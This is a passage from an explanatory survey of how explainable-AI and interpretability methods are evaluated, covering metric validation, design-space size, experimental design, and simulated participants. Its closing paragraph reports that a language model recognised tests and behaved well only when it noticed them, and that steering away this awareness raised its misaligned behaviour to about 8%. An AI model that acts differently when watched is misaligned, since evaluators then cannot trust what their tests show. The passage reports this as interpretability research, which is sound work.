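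For sparse autoencoders, Chanin used artificial activations made by adding together known patterns from a set of 16,384. A good metric should give higher scores to autoencoders whose features match these patterns more closely. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the artificial data and built a perfect one directly from the true patterns. On the spurious correlation removal metric, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35, even at the standard setting of 10 deleted features. With 500 deleted features, autoencoders that matched the true patterns better tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

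Sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few of the autoencoder's features, did better. Its scores were generally higher when the features matched the true patterns more closely. It can be used to identify a bad autoencoder, but it doesn't distinguish well between good ones. With 16 features from nearly every trained autoencoder, the classifier detected single patterns with more than 99% accuracy, although the autoencoders' average similarity to the true patterns ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

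If a metric fails when the answer is known, there is little reason to trust it when the answer is unknown, particularly if it also behaves oddly on a real language model, as spurious correlation removal did during training. Passing is weaker evidence, because real models may be less tidy than the test cases. Chanin's artificial activations are built as sums of a few separate patterns, but researchers only hope that language models' activations are too. The planted circuit performs one simple task, which a trained network may spread over many overlapping routes. Some metrics can't be tested this way at all. Automated interpretability, for example, needs features that someone can describe in words, and the artificial patterns have no meaning.

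Results can also change from one artificial model to the next. When Chanin varied the design of the artificial data within reasonable limits, the correlation between the spurious correlation removal metric and the true match ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who tested only one version could therefore have approved or rejected the metric, depending on which version they chose.

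## How large is the design space, and why can it not be tested in full?

Trying several versions of the artificial data would guard against that accident, but the data are only one choice a researcher makes when evaluating explanations. Each kind of choice is a dimension of the design space.

| Dimension | Examples of choices |
|---|---|
| Explanation method | SHAP, Integrated Gradients |
| Hyperparameters | Baseline of zero, average baseline |
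| Model | Small decision tree, large neural network |
| Data | Photographs, medical scans |
| Task | Choosing the better model, catching a wrong prediction |
| Metric and its settings | Deletion with black patches, deletion with blurring |
| User | Crowd worker, fraud analyst |
| Presentation | Bar chart of three features, bar chart of ten |

A cell combines one choice from each of the eight rows, so multiplying the number of choices in each row gives the number of cells. Two choices per row would give 2⁸ = 256 cells. Ten per row would give 100 million, and an eleventh explanation method would then add another 10 million.

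Most rows contain several smaller choices. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier et al., 2024) compared ways of explaining neural networks that detect damaged barley grains in photographs. Many explanation methods give each pixel three attributions, one for each colour channel. The paper tested four ways of combining the three into one number. It also illustrated four ways of scaling the results before drawing the heat map, such as dividing by the largest value in that map or in a whole set of maps. Together, these choices can turn one set of attributions into 16 different heat maps.

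### Counting the cells of a large benchmark

The LATEC benchmark had 7,560 combinations of method, network, dataset and metric. Multiplying 14 attribution methods by 3 networks, 9 datasets and 20 metrics gives the same number, but this is a coincidence. The benchmark had 17 methods, and some of them worked only in certain cases. Three methods use attention, so Klein and colleagues could apply them only to Transformers, which were one of the three types of network for each kind of data. They also left out GradCAM and two related methods for point clouds. The pairs of method and network were therefore:

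- Images: 14 × 3 + 3 = 45
- Volumes: 14 × 3 + 3 = 45
- Point clouds: 11 × 3 + 3 = 36

This makes 126 pairs. With three datasets for each kind of data and 20 metrics, the total is 126 × 3 × 20 = 7,560 combinations. The simpler multiplication gives the same total because the attention methods add nine pairs and the omissions for point clouds remove nine. If every method had worked in every case, there would have been 17 × 3 × 9 × 20 = 9,180 combinations.

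The count leaves out hyperparameters. Klein and colleagues used one group of settings per method for each kind of data, which they chose by looking at heat maps for five examples from each dataset. Integrated Gradients always had a baseline of zero and averaged the slopes at 30 steps. Trying four values for each of five settings would have multiplied the number of combinations by 4⁵ = 1,024, to 7,741,440. Integrated Gradients and the deletion metric alone have five settings between them, since the first has a baseline and a number of steps, and the second has a replacement colour, an order of removal and a number of pixels to remove at a time.

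Computers could still do this much work. Klein and colleagues calculated 50 scores for each combination, so the larger benchmark would require about 387 million scores. At one second per score, one machine would need about 12 years, but a thousand machines could finish in less than five days.

Some scores take far more than a second to compute. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that estimate how much each training example influenced a prediction. To score such a method, researchers usually retrain the model on random parts of the training data and check whether the estimates predict how its output changes. This can require retraining the model hundreds or thousands of times.

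### The cost of a cell that needs people

Dinu and colleagues varied only four things in their experiment on Airbnb prices: the explanation (four kinds), the version of the data (two), the number of features in the chart (ten) and the listing (ten). This gives 4 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 800 cells. Their 796 participants made ten choices each, or 7,960 in total, which is about ten per cell.

Ten responses are too few to judge a cell by itself. If everyone were guessing, about one cell in six would still have at least seven of its ten answers right. Dinu and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing all the cells together in one statistical model, which required assumptions about how the dimensions combine.

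Suppose they had instead wanted to tell a cell in which people are right 55% of the time from one in which they are right 50% of the time. The standard formula for the number of responses in each cell is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of correct answers. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.55 and 0.50, *n* is about 1,560. Collecting that many responses for each of the 800 cells would take about 1.25 million responses in total, or 125,000 people giving ten each.

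The formula assumes that responses are independent, which is reasonable if each person sees each listing only once, because nobody then answers twice in the same cell. If each person gave all ten responses in one cell, and any two responses from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the researchers would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many responses.

A less ambitious study would need fewer responses. Comparing each cell with a fixed 50% would take about 780 responses per cell, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about a quarter as many responses as detecting a 5-point difference. But 800 tests at the 5% level would produce about 40 false alarms even if everyone were guessing. Using a threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely would roughly triple the number of responses needed.

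Testing these 800 cells would be expensive but possible. It would cost about $312,000 at $2.50 per person, the rate Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid in their first apartment experiment. But every cell would involve the same task, novices from the same crowdworking site, one style of chart and one way of computing SHAP values. Testing five tasks, five groups of users and four styles of chart would multiply the cost by 100, to about $31 million, and require 12.5 million participants.

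Specialists are also much harder to recruit than crowd workers. In the fraud study, 37 people made about 100 decisions each. At that rate, testing even the original 800 cells would require more than 12,000 people.

### What "intractable" means here

In computer science, a problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial as the input gets larger, whatever algorithm we use. Dinu and colleagues don't prove that evaluation is intractable in this sense. The number of cells does grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but that alone doesn't make the best cell hard to find. There are more than two quintillion ways to order 20 names, yet a computer can alphabetise them almost instantly because it doesn't have to try every order.

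They claim that testing the full design space is impractical because every new dimension multiplies the work, and when the outcome depends on people, each combination needs new responses. Testing one dimension at a time to save work is risky because the dimensions interact.

The design space also keeps changing, because engineers retrain models and researchers publish new methods. A complete table would be out of date before anyone finished it. Even existing methods are easy to miss. Klein and colleagues reviewed 18 earlier comparisons of explanation methods for images, and none of them included Expected Gradients, which was among the best in LATEC.

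The lack of a universal measure adds to the difficulty. An engineer tuning a price model can let a computer try thousands of settings and keep the one with the smallest error. Tětková and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for explanations, because no single metric measures how good an explanation is overall. If a universal measure existed and took little compute, a program could search for good settings without testing every cell.

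### How much do the settings matter?

Researchers cannot ignore the factor of 1,024, because settings can make a large difference. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested several explanation methods on 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers. Many heat maps changed substantially when the researchers altered a single setting.

For Occlusion, the important setting is the size of the patch that covers part of the image. Bansal and colleagues made two black images, one with a tennis ball 19 pixels wide and the other with a ball 84 pixels wide. The heat map for the large ball was blank with patches of up to 29 pixels, because hiding a small part of the ball hardly affected the classifier. When the patch was larger than the small ball, so was the highlighted area. The right patch size therefore depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know in advance.

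Some settings affect scores much more than others. LIME can divide an image into irregular regions called superpixels, then hide random combinations of them. Changing the number of superpixels made LIME's average insertion score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed, which determines the combinations LIME hides. A researcher comparing methods could therefore fix the seed and concentrate on the number of superpixels.

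This ratio is so large partly because Bansal and colleagues averaged the scores over all the images before measuring the variation. If the seed affects each image independently, averaging over 1,735 images shrinks its effect by a factor of about 42, the square root of 1,735. The seed can still change the explanation a user sees for a single image, even though it may hardly affect a comparison of methods.

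Different settings can also move a method from the top of a ranking to near the bottom. In the barley study, Tětková and colleagues tested three versions of LRP, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers. The versions differed only in their rules for passing importance from each layer to the one before it. For grains with missing skin, the three versions ranked first, fourth and thirteenth out of 14.

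The model's settings can also change an explanation while hardly affecting accuracy. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) trained 10,000 models to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, one for each combination of 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps coefficients small) and 100 ways of splitting the patients into training and test groups. The strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. But the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models, and in none for weakly regularised ones.

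Both sets of explanations may be faithful, but an evaluation of one trained model may not apply to another that looks interchangeable.

Averaging doesn't remove the problem. Bensmail also simulated researchers who train models across a range of strengths, average the explanations and report the top 50 genes. The resulting list resembled different models depending on where the researcher had centred the range. None of the 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range included HMGCS2.

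Other results are more reassuring. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested the effect of grouping people's ages before passing them to a trained model that predicts whether they earn more than $50,000. Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people under six groupings. Both methods involve random sampling, so Patel compared the changes with those from rerunning each method on the original ages.

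KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed by more than this random variation in all six groupings, while LIME's did in only two. LIME's results also varied more from run to run, which makes a real change harder to detect. But the order of the features hardly changed. The median rank correlation between the old and new orders was above 0.979 for every grouping, and the top three features usually stayed the same.

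A faithful method should have changed the attribution for age, because the grouping changed what the model received. In one grouping, everyone aged 44 to 90 counted as 67, so the model treated a 45-year-old as 22 years older. Patel proves that KernelSHAP then gives exactly the same result as if the grouped ages were people's real ages. In this example, a user who only wants to know which features matter most could ignore the grouping, but someone who quotes the exact contribution of age could not.

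Klein and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the settings, and concluded that the rankings of the best methods were robust. But they checked only three methods on one image dataset, with three groups of settings for each. Most of the differences in scores were not statistically significant, although the amount of noise in Expected Gradients clearly affected its robustness and complexity scores. They also tested the scores rather than the rankings, and a small change in score can reverse the order of two methods that are close. The results suggest that these three methods don't need careful tuning on ordinary photographs, but they aren't enough to justify ignoring the settings of the other 14 methods.

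### When is a sample enough?

No science tests every combination of conditions. Doctors prescribe drugs to patients whose exact mix of age, weight, diet and other medicines never occurred in a trial. Likewise, the size of the design space is not a decisive objection to evaluating explanations, because testing a sample of combinations is enough if it lets researchers predict the results for the rest.

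Predicting the results in untested cells from those in tested ones is easy if the dimensions don't interact, because each choice then raises or lowers the result by the same amount whatever the other choices are. The results in the 800 cells of the Airbnb experiment would depend on only 23 numbers, which are the result in a reference cell and the effects of switching to each of the 3 other explanations, the other version of the data, the 9 other numbers of features, and the 9 other listings. If each pair of dimensions can interact but larger groups can't, there are 179 numbers to estimate. With no limit on interactions, the result in each cell may be impossible to predict from the others.

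The larger the design space, the more it helps if few dimensions interact. Eight dimensions with ten choices each give 100 million combinations, but 73 numbers are enough to describe the results if no dimensions interact, and 2,341 if they interact only in pairs.

Researchers can also run fewer tests if some dimensions hardly affect the results. In LATEC, the rankings of methods were generally similar across datasets and networks within each kind of data, although the rankings of LRP and the GradCAM family varied across networks. If datasets and networks made no difference, Klein and colleagues could have used one dataset and one network for each kind of data, testing 17 methods on images, 17 on volumes and 14 on point clouds. With 20 metrics, that makes 960 cells instead of 7,560.

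The rankings did not carry over so well between kinds of data. On convolutional networks, LIME ranked last of 14 methods for faithfulness on images but tied for second of 11 on point clouds.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also hope to reduce the number of tests by grouping similar tasks. They suggest that preventing medical errors at the bedside and identifying inappropriate language on social media may require similar explanations, because both involve a fairly quick decision about a single case. A scientist looking for patterns in a large dataset may have days to study an explanation and need something quite different. If this is right, researchers could test one task from each group. Doshi-Velez and Kim present it as a hypothesis, though, and confirming it would require testing several tasks in each group.

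Settings do sometimes interact strongly, and this can make a careful experiment misleading. TRAK, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues studied, compresses information about the model into a chosen number of dimensions. In earlier experiments, keeping more dimensions made the results worse, which was puzzling because it should preserve more information. Wang and colleagues showed that the regularisation had been too weak. When they tuned its strength, more dimensions gave better results. A researcher who varied only the number of dimensions could therefore have recommended the wrong number, even if every score was measured correctly.

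The effect of a setting can also depend on the model. Bansal and colleagues tested a method that looks for the smallest area of an image that, when blurred, makes a classifier lose confidence. A stronger blur made the heat maps noisier for an ordinary network but smoother for a network trained to resist small changes in the image.

In the barley study, Tětková and colleagues ranked the methods by their average scores for missing skin and for a fungal infection. One version of LRP came first and Vanilla Gradients came last for both, but Occlusion was third for missing skin and twelfth for the infection. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.51. Testing only one kind of damage would therefore have identified the best and worst methods for the other, but it would have been a poor guide to the methods in between.

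These examples all use computed scores. Among the experiments with people, the Airbnb study suggests that interactions can be large. Ridge coefficients did best on dense data and worst on sparse data, although some of this difference may be because the comparisons were not equally difficult.

Smaller interactions are difficult to detect. Finding a 5-point difference between two explanations takes about 3,100 responses in total. Finding out whether the difference is 5 points larger for loan officers than for crowd workers takes about 12,500, because there are four groups instead of two and each needs twice as many responses. Half of those responses would have to come from loan officers.

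## How can methods be compared without testing every combination?

Few banks could collect thousands of responses from loan officers to detect a single interaction effect. Researchers can instead test some combinations and predict the rest, replace human participants with a cheaper substitute, or discard poor explanations before anyone sees them. Each approach replaces some testing with an assumption about the untested combinations.

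### Filling in a matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that their matrix of tasks and methods could predict which methods are promising for a new task. With 100 tasks and 50 methods, the matrix has 5,000 cells. Suppose that three factors determine how well a method works. Each task then has three numbers for how much it depends on each factor, and each method has three for how much of each factor it supplies. The result for a task and a method is

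*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃,

where the *a*s belong to the task and the *b*s to the method. This takes 300 + 150 = 450 numbers. Nine are redundant, because different sets of numbers can produce the same matrix, so 441 free numbers determine all 5,000 cells. Such a matrix has rank 3.

Researchers would test some combinations of method and task, find the numbers that best fit the results, and use them to predict the rest. Suppose there are only two factors, detail and ease of reading. Method A has 3 units of detail and 1 of ease, method B has 1 and 3, and method C has 4 and 1. On a new task, A adds 11 correct decisions per hundred and B adds 9. If each unit of detail adds *a*₁ correct decisions per hundred and each unit of ease adds *a*₂, then 3*a*₁ + *a*₂ = 11 and *a*₁ + 3*a*₂ = 9, so *a*₁ = 3 and *a*₂ = 2. We can predict that C will add 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14, although nobody has tried it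 on this task.

Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize about the underlying factors that distinguish tasks and methods. Tasks may differ in whether the user needs to understand one decision or a general pattern, which part of the problem is incompletely specified and how badly, how much time the user has, and how expert the user is. Methods may differ in the units they use (such as features or prototypes), how many units they show, whether they group those units into larger ones, how the units combine, and how they convey uncertainty. Researchers could study each factor in cheaper experiments with simplified tasks.

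The matrix allows a method's relative performance to depend on the task, as it did in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022). When crowd workers judged whether increasing a feature would raise a model's output, they were right 69.4% of the time with LIME and 41.4% with SHAP. When they judged whether the training data contained a certain error, they were right 48.0% of the time with LIME and 67.4% with SHAP. Two factors can reproduce this reversal, but one positive factor can't.

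The prediction fails if success depends on many factors, or on something specific to one pairing of task and method. An untested task has no scores to predict from, so researchers have to try at least three methods on it before they can use a rank-3 matrix to predict how the others will do. The tested cells may also be unrepresentative, since researchers tend to try a method where they expect it to work.

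Even 441 cells would take about 690,000 responses, at the 1,560 per cell needed to detect a 5-point difference. Fewer responses per cell might be enough, because each factor is estimated from many cells. Each cell also covers a narrow case. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's example, one cell records how well a decision tree with a depth below 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a shared collection of real problems, linked to specialists who have agreed to evaluate methods for pay.

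### Testing a fraction of the combinations

Statisticians use fractional factorial designs to study several choices at once. Suppose a bank has seven pairs of options:

- A: LIME or SHAP
- B: three features shown or ten
- C: crowd workers or loan officers
- D: car loans or mortgages
- E: predicting the effect of a change or finding an error in the data
- F: a chart or a written explanation
- G: replacing missing features with zero or with the average

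There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, but a well-known design uses only 16. The researcher codes the two options in each pair as −1 and +1 and includes every combination of A, B, C and D. The other three follow from the rules E = A × B × C, F = B × C × D and G = A × C × D. Each option then appears in eight of the 16 combinations. To estimate the effect of the method, the researcher compares the average result of the eight combinations that use LIME with that of the eight that use SHAP.

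Every response contributes to all seven comparisons, so about 3,100 responses, or 195 per combination, are enough to detect a 5-point difference between the options in any pair. Starting from one combination and changing one option at a time would require eight combinations with 1,560 responses each, or about 12,500 in total, for the same precision. Half of the 3,100 responses would still have to come from loan officers.

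The 16 combinations separate the average effect of each choice from the interactions between pairs of choices, but they don't fully separate those interactions from one another. Because E = A × B × C, and A × A is always 1, A × E equals B × C, and so does D × F. The interactions between method and task, between number of features and user, and between type of loan and format therefore leave the same pattern in the results. If the researcher finds this pattern, any of the three could be responsible, and if two of them work in opposite directions, they may cancel out. All 21 pairs fall into seven such groups of three. Separating the interactions within a group requires more combinations or a good reason to rule some of them out.

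In Chen and colleagues' results, people were right 58.7% of the time with LIME and 54.4% with SHAP, averaged over the two tasks, so LIME looks slightly better overall. But on the second task, finding data errors, people were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP. If method and task didn't interact, SHAP's 28-point deficit on the first task would also apply to the second, and that figure would be only 20.0%.

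A fractional design may not save much in an online experiment. The bank could spread the same 3,100 responses over all 128 combinations, about 24 in each, and estimate the average effects just as precisely. It could also tell all the pairwise interactions apart if they were large. With 3,100 responses, the gap between two methods would have to differ by about 10 points between tasks. Fractional designs are more useful when each combination is expensive to set up, for instance because it requires retraining a model.

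### Deciding what to test as results arrive

With a design fixed in advance, a researcher collects as many responses for bad explanations as for good ones. A researcher with 16 explanations could instead collect 100 responses for each, drop the worse half, and repeat, doubling the number of new responses per explanation each round. After four rounds, the last two explanations would have 1,500 responses each, for a total of 6,400 across the experiment. Collecting 1,500 for all 16 would take 24,000.

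This saves work only if early results predict later ones. Suppose people are right 55% of the time with the best explanation and 50% with each of the other 15. After 100 responses for each explanation, the best one still has about a one-in-six chance of being in the worse half. A larger first round would reduce this risk, but wouldn't help if the early rounds used an unrepresentative task. A researcher who began with the question about increasing a feature would probably drop SHAP and never discover that it was good for finding data errors.

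Active learning, another adaptive approach, aims to learn about the whole design space instead of finding a winner. Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers run a few randomly chosen experiments and fit a statistical model that predicts the results of all the others. They then run the experiments that should be most informative, such as those with the least certain predictions, update the model and repeat. If the model is badly chosen, some of its wrong predictions may have high certainty, so researchers never run the experiments that would expose the mistake. Random sampling is less efficient but doesn't depend on the model in this way.

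### Mapping the space and predicting new results

Active learning is one option within what Almaatouq and colleagues call integrative experiment design. They object that social scientists commonly vary one or two things and fix everything else more or less arbitrarily. If two such experiments disagree, nobody can tell whether one is wrong or some unrecorded difference explains both results. They propose that researchers instead list the dimensions on which experiments can differ, sample points from across the resulting space, and judge a theory by how well it predicts results at new points.

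For example, Baribault and colleagues (2018) tested the claim that cues people can't consciously see affect whether they answer quickly or carefully. They randomly varied 16 details of the original experiment, such as the colour of the cue, across nearly 5,000 small experiments. The cues had an effect only in conditions where people could see them. Repeating the original experiment with more participants would not have revealed this, because those details would have stayed the same.

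Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) later tested the approach in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, using games in which players decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. In some games, players could also pay to punish one another. They varied 14 features, including the size of the group, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They first ran 320 conditions once each, in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was possible. They then fitted a model with interactions between pairs of features and tested its predictions on 20 new pairs of conditions, running each condition 8 to 12 times. In total, 7,100 people took part.

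In the new games, the effect of punishment on the group's earnings ranged from a 44% reduction to a 29% increase. The model accounted for 53% of the variation in earnings with punishment, compared with 2% for the average forecast of 53 academics and 5% for that of 500 laypeople. None of the 553 forecasters did better than the model. The model also revealed interactions, such as longer games making punishment more effective only if players could chat.

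This is good evidence that a sparse sample can predict untested cells even when the dimensions interact. However, with only 20 new pairs, the 95% interval for the model's advantage over the academics just includes zero. Alsobay and colleagues kept the type of participant constant and say that including different populations would probably make prediction harder. An evaluation of explanations would have to include both novices and loan officers if it was meant to apply to both.

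Explanation methods are also hard to place in the space. Most features of the games are numbers or on–off switches, so a new game has a clear position. A name like "LIME" or "SHAP" doesn't give a method a position, so results for 50 named methods don't predict the result for another. Researchers would have to describe each method by properties such as the number and type of units it shows. Doshi-Velez and Kim's factors are a reasonable first list, but if the list omits something important, two explanations with identical descriptions could have very different effects.

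Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2024) object that integrative design can't guarantee that results will hold outside the experiment. They prefer representative design, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced about seventy years earlier. In this design, researchers sample situations from the environment they want to draw conclusions about. A bank, for example, would test explanations on a random sample of its own applications and loan officers. This would help the bank learn how an explanation will work in its branches, but it would provide little information about rare combinations and none about the needs of radiologists.

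### Training a machine to use the explanation

All these approaches still need people for every combination tested. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this need by training a machine-learning model, which they call an agent, to answer the questions they would put to participants. The agent receives the same information as a participant, such as a data point and its SHAP values, and is trained on a set of questions with their correct answers. Its accuracy on new questions indicates how much useful information the explanation contains.

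For the question about data errors, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of adults earning more than $50,000 with the average, 38, in some of the datasets. For each task, they recruited 20 crowd workers for each of the four kinds of information. The agents' results come from the largest sets they tried.

| Information shown | Effect of a change: agent | Effect of a change: people | Data error: agent | Data error: people |
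|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, and the curves are the explanation. The first task is about the model's behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP can be uninformative about this, which fits LIME's advantage on the task.

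The agents correctly identified the explanations that clearly helped people on each task, and they reproduced the reversal between LIME and SHAP. Their results also matched the order found in an earlier study by Hase and Bansal, in which people correctly predicted a model's output 81.9% of the time with LIME, 75.8% with Anchors, which gives if–then rules, and 70.7% with no explanation. The uncertainty in that study was large enough that the order could be partly due to chance.

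Small differences in agents' performance did not hold for people. On the first task, the agent did 4.6 points better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did 7.2 points worse. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to rely only on large differences and to use agents to choose what to test on people. Agents can also help researchers choose settings, such as how many data points to show. An agent found the data error 63.2% of the time with SHAP values for one data point and 84% of the time with values for ten. Chen and colleagues then showed people 1,000 points at a time in scatter plots.

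The method assumes that a person can use any information that a machine can extract. If an agent can't learn to answer the question from an explanation, most people probably can't either, unless they have knowledge that the agent lacks. An agent's success is weaker evidence that people can use the explanation, because scrambling the order of the features in the same way every time would hardly affect many agents but would make a chart very hard for a person to read. Agents also receive the numbers directly, so the method can't compare a bar chart with a scatter plot.

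### Language models as participants

A language model needs no task-specific training and can process roughly the same text as a human participant. *ConSim* (2025) used language models to test concept-based explanations at a much larger scale than is practical with people. It presents the results as an approximation that can help researchers decide whether a human study is worthwhile.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested how well this works. They adapted five published human studies for 14 models that accept both text and images, then compared the models' rankings of the explanations with the human rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

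| Purpose of the explanation | What the models ranked | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading people to watch a film | Six conditions | 0.76 |
| Teaching people to make predictions | Three conditions | 0.71 |
| Helping people decide when to rely on AI | Three conditions | 0.67 |
| Helping people improve a model | Three conditions | 0.57 |
| Advising rejected loan applicants | 200 plans | 0.51 |

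In the loan advice study, the correlation only measures the extent to which the models became less willing to follow a plan as it called for larger changes.

Scores averaged 0.65 overall and ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71, lower than GPT-5 mini, so a more advanced model was not always a better substitute.

These correlations are less impressive than they look because three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, and half of those orders correlate with the human order at 0.5 or more. The models reached at least 0.5 in 39 of 42 cases, which is much better than chance, but they got the whole order right in only 18. A model can reach 0.5 even if it ranks the wrong condition first.

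The human ranking may also be wrong. In the teaching study, people were right 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% of the time in the three conditions, and a repeat of the study might rank them differently. The uncertainty intervals that Kenny and colleagues report treat the human ranking as fixed. They also changed some of the tasks. For the teaching study, they replaced data about blood alcohol with invented data, in case the models had already learned the formula. For the study of reliance on AI, they used only one of two datasets in the main results because the models did so well on the other without help.

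Kenny and colleagues explain that a model should rank two explanations in the same order as people do if the errors in its scores differ by less than the human scores do. For example, if people are right 70% of the time with one explanation and 60% with the other, and the model is right 95% and 88% of the time, the model's scores are too high by 25 and 28 points. These errors differ by 3 points, less than the 10-point gap between the human scores, so the order stays the same. If people scored 61% with the first explanation and the model's errors were unchanged, the model would score 86% and 88% and rank the second explanation first. Language models, like trained agents, are therefore least reliable when two explanations are almost equally good, which is when researchers most need help choosing between them.

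Collecting more responses from a model doesn't solve this. With 100 responses, the models reproduced about 93% of the pairwise orderings they gave with all the data, but a model can be consistent and still disagree with people. Repeated answers from one model don't reproduce the differences between a novice and a loan officer, so researchers could easily miss an interaction between explanations and users.

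Studies outside explainable AI give further reasons for caution. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that models and people responded differently from each other when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning. This happened even with Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to test an AI agent, calls simulated users unreliable proxies for real ones. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking language models against people in every new application. This would use up much of the saving, unless checks in a few cells justified trusting the model in many similar ones.

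### Discarding explanations that another beats

Researchers can also reduce the number of explanations before testing them on people. Stefanowski describes this approach for counterfactuals, where no single method is best on all the usual measures. In *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) ran nine methods and kept only the explanations that no other explanation dominated.

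In their worked example, the nine methods produced 82 counterfactuals for a 24-year-old man in a dataset about income. The researchers removed five that did not change the model's prediction and another 18 that changed his race, sex or native country, leaving 59. They scored these on three criteria: how little they changed, how closely they resembled real cases, and how many of the most similar cases the model put in the new class. They then removed every counterfactual that was dominated, meaning that another was at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one. Only 13 remained. Across four datasets, this last step removed an average of 83% of the explanations left after the earlier removals, without weighting the criteria.

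To choose one of the 13 explanations, Stępka and colleagues put the criteria on a common scale and picked the explanation closest to an imagined ideal with the best score found on each criterion. This treats the three criteria as equally important, which is itself a choice of weights. They then tried 136 sets of weights, and on the income data their approach gave the best result among the methods they compared for about 85% of the sets. Nobody knows how people's weights are distributed, so this doesn't mean that 85% of people would prefer it.

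The selected counterfactual gave the man capital gains of $17,327 instead of none. It counts as actionable because it doesn't alter his race, sex or native country, but few people could follow such advice. Discarding dominated explanations is safe only if the criteria cover everything that matters to the user. A more practical explanation may have been among the 46 that Stępka and colleagues discarded for being worse on their three criteria. They left it to future research to find out whether their selections match what people want.

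Dominance removes very little when applied to the human results from Chen and colleagues, with each task as a criterion. LIME eliminates the no-explanation condition by beating it on both tasks, but LIME, SHAP and GAM all remain. Neither SHAP nor GAM dominates the other, but only because of differences of 3 to 4 points, which could easily be chance.

### Cost and interactions

| Strategy | Main cost | Interactions it can detect |
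|---|---|---|
| Matrix of tasks and methods | People in some of the cells | Between task and method, if a few factors explain them |
| 16-combination design | People in 16 of 128 cells | Between pairs of choices, but mixed in groups of three |
| Dropping weak candidates | People, mostly for the leading explanations | None involving explanations already dropped |
| Integrative design | People in a broad sample of cells | Those the statistical model includes, if large enough |
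| Trained agents | Computing and questions with known answers | Those that depend on the information available |
| Language models | Computing and checks against people | Some, but those involving types of user are doubtful |
| Dominance | Scoring every explanation on every criterion | None, unless researchers score each setting separately |

A bank could combine several of these strategies. It might use trained agents to reject explanations that lack the necessary information, and dominance to remove those that are worse than another explanation on every criterion its loan officers care about. It could then test the rest with loan officers on a broad sample of tasks and settings, holding back some combinations to check its predictions.

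Holding back cells would reveal mistakes in the predictions but not in the screening, because the officers would never see the rejected explanations. The bank should therefore include a few randomly chosen rejected explanations in the human tests. If the officers do as well with them as with the explanations that passed, the screening has saved money by discarding explanations that work.

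## Can success at a stated task replace a general measure?

A bank that tests explanations on its own loan officers does not need a general score for interpretability. It only needs to know whether the officers make better decisions with an explanation than without one. Some researchers now want to judge all interpretability research similarly, by what it lets someone do. This resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation, but with more emphasis on whether a method without interpretability would have worked just as well.

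### Proxy tasks and actions

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team changed the way it measures progress. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The error fell, but nobody knew how small it had to be before an autoencoder became useful.

The team now starts with a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) go well. It then chooses a proxy task, an objective test of progress that researchers can run on today's models. (Buçinca and colleagues used "proxy task" to mean predicting a model's output.) A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. They should try the simplest methods first, such as rewording a prompt, and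 develop new ones only if those fail.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presents work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, as one case in which a simple method worked better than complex ones. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend, unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers at Anthropic made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

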